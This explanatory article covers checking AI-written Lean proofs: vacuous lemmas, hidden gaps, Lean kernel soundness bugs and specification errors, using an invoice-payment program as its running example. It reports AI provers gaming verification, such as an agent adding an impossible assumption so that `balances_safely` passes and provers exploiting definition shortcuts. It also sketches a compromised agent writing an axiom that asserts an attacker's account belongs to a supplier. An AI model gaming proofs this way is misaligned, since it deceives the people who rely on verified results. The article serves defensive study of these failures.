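Lean rejects `balances`, although the statement looks obvious, because subtraction on `Nat` stops at zero. If the invoice is for 4,200 euros and the credit note for 5,000, the payment is 0, and 0 + 5,000 is not 4,200. The arithmetic tool `omega` therefore finds no proof.

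The agent then tries to repair the statement by adding an assumption. It should have assumed that the credit note is no larger than the invoice, but in `balances_safely` it assumes that the credit is below zero, which is impossible for a `Nat`. A statement about cases that never arise is true whatever it claims, so the proof is valid and Lean accepts it. The lemma can't make a later proof wrong, because any proof that used it would first have to show that some credit is below zero. But an employee who sees the name `balances_safely` in the library may believe that the program handles credit notes correctly.

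### Sharing lemmas between provers

*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a language model that writes a proof as separate lemmas instead of one long text. Lean shows which lemmas the model has proved and which are missing, and the system can combine lemmas from different attempts at the same problem. Seed-Prover's successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), submits one lemma at a time. Once a lemma compiles, the system stores it for later steps, so the model doesn't have to write it again.

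*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes agents that share a graph of lemmas. Each entry records which lemmas it should depend on, which results will use it, and whether it has a proof. An agent reads the graph before starting on a group of goals, then proves a goal directly or proposes new lemmas, preferably ones that help with several goals. Proposed lemmas enter the graph marked `@proved: false`, and the prompt includes a warning that they may be wrong. This mark is only useful if Lean's check determines it, rather than the agent that wrote the lemma.

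A theorem that relies on an unproved lemma is not proved either. In Lean, authors can write `sorry` in place of any part of a proof, and Lean will assume the missing part. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the editor shows check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if a lemma it uses contains such a gap. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every unproved assumption behind the theorem, including those inherited from lemmas.

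*ProofEvolve* (2026) uses a stricter entry test. It took machine-written proofs from another project and checked each one in a fresh process with a 300-second limit. It kept a proof only if the proof had no gaps, the kernel accepted it for the stated theorem, and it used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. PerMIT's proofs use only two of these axioms. The third, choice, lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The resulting library held 20,554 theorems with their proofs.

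This test would still admit `balances_safely`. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), in which agents prove that Rust programs meet their specifications, adds a rule that would exclude it. Agents can experiment on scratch copies, but in an official submission they may only fill in the proof. The theorem and the generated code around it must match the originals byte for byte, so an agent cannot add an assumption. Lean then rechecks each accepted proof in a clean copy of the project. An agent that believes a theorem is false can return it with a reason. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 completed a proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes, using three official checks.

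### Axioms, the build environment and the kernel

Hidden gaps in proofs occur in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, because they relied on a placeholder. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

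Lean can also check a calculation by running compiled code instead of evaluating it in the kernel, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem by exploiting a fault in one of Lean's string functions, not in the kernel. `#print axioms` lists any reliance on compiled code, so a library that permits only the three standard axioms would refuse such a proof.

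A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so a hostile file could take over the machine or change how Lean interprets a theorem. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the tool comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and runs the kernel on it again outside the sandbox. It also checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

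The kernel can have bugs too. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed five faults that let someone prove `False` with a specially constructed input, and every other statement follows from `False`. The table draws on the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference. Nanoda and lean4lean are independently written kernels.

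| Fix released | Fault | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A hostile program in the same process could trick the kernel | Comparator was safe |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types | Comparator was fooled; nanoda did not have the bug |
| 21 August | The answer to a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether some terms were propositions | Nanoda was fooled; lean4lean probably was not |
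| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not use this runtime were safe |

AI systems helped people find or exploit all five faults. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and this revealed the fault fixed on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An OpenAI researcher found the three August faults using the company's internal models.

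According to the release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the August faults need deliberately constructed input and don't threaten people who check only their own work. A library that accepts proofs from possibly hostile agents has to expect such input. Requiring two independent kernels to agree would have stopped most of these exploits, but Kumar also showed that a single file could exploit both the July fault and a separate bug in nanoda.

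Mario Carneiro is proving a kernel correct in Lean itself, and his *Lean4Lean* reports that this work has already exposed one soundness bug. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that such a proof would still depend on the consistency of the theory used to prove it.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A perfect kernel would still accept `balances_safely`, because its input contains only the formal statement, not what the company meant by it. This is the specification gap. The statement may leave out a condition or include an impossible one, or it may use a definition that differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Even if the statement says exactly what its writer intended, the writer may have overlooked something important.

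Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Automated checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these sets, which total about 10,000 problems. For 398 of the warnings, the checks mechanically confirmed a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these numbers don't give an error rate. Some statements were about "positive integers" but included zero, and others contained the same subtraction error as the payment program. One gave the wrong solution to an equation because the original English problem had swapped two variables.

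Provers also exploit definitions. In one research swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, for 34 of 71 tasks, Lean accepted a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. `#print axioms` does not reveal this, because the shortcut changes what the theorem means without adding an assumption to its proof. In a shared library, a compromised agent that can edit definitions could change the meaning of theorems that other agents then prove honestly. Provers should therefore be able to add lemmas but not edit the definitions or the theorems they are asked to prove, a restriction like PatchBoard's write contracts.

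People still have to read the statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes this step for a large proof in quantum complexity theory. Automated tests confirmed that the proof had no gaps and that the main theorem used only the three standard axioms. The team and a mathematician who had co-written the original paper then read the main theorem and every definition behind it, down to Lean's basic terms. Reading the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it catches errors the kernel can't. In another project, on the theory of gases, Gusev and Bernal Neira report that a reviewer found a theorem that was true only because one of its classes of functions contained only the zero function.

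### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

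For these results, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new and interesting, while the rest require someone to follow the whole argument. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

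A kernel catches sign errors in proof steps. But it is unclear from the press accounts whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, so the withdrawals don't show how much more reliable the formalised results are. Some of the 14 revisions changed statements, assumptions or citations, which people would need to check even if every proof were in Lean.

OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did have a Lean proof. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the argument, and formalising and checking it took another 17. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September, mathematicians were still reviewing the result, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

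### Why no proof can settle who owns an account

This approach also works for some software, because what a program should compute can often be stated as exactly as a theorem. Slides published by Lean (2026) include a theorem that an implementation of zlib, a common compression format, recovers the original data after compressing and then decompressing it, provided the data fits within a size limit. The theorem does not cover damaged files that the compressor could never have produced, so developers would need to state and prove a separate theorem about those.

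The company could likewise prove that its payment program pays only accounts in the supplier register. It could not prove that the register is right. Suppose an agent wants to add the attacker's account number to the library of proved facts:

```lean
opaque BelongsTo : String → String → Prop

axiom bank_details :
  BelongsTo "9905513874" "S-42"

theorem safe_to_pay :
    BelongsTo "9905513874" "S-42" :=
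  bank_details
```

The kernel accepts `safe_to_pay` because it follows from `bank_details`, an axiom that the agent simply wrote down. A library that permits only the three standard axioms would reject the theorem, but it would also reject it if the account number were the supplier's real one, because the claim would still be an extra axiom. If the agent made the claim an assumption of the theorem instead, the theorem would pass the axiom check but prove only that the account belongs to the supplier if it belongs to the supplier.

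Ownership of a bank account does not follow from definitions. It depends on what the supplier and its bank have done, and a proof can only connect a record of those facts to a conclusion. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) demonstrates this limit with computer models of games. Its Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs in a test, and a separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never be met. Neither detected any of the errors that the researchers had deliberately put into the models' rules, because the proofs were valid for the rules as written.

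The researchers could find such an error by playing the game and comparing the result with the model's prediction. In the invoice example, the employee could find it by phoning the supplier. A proof can still make that call more useful. If the payment program's proof assumes only that the register is correct, the employee knows to check the account number in the register.
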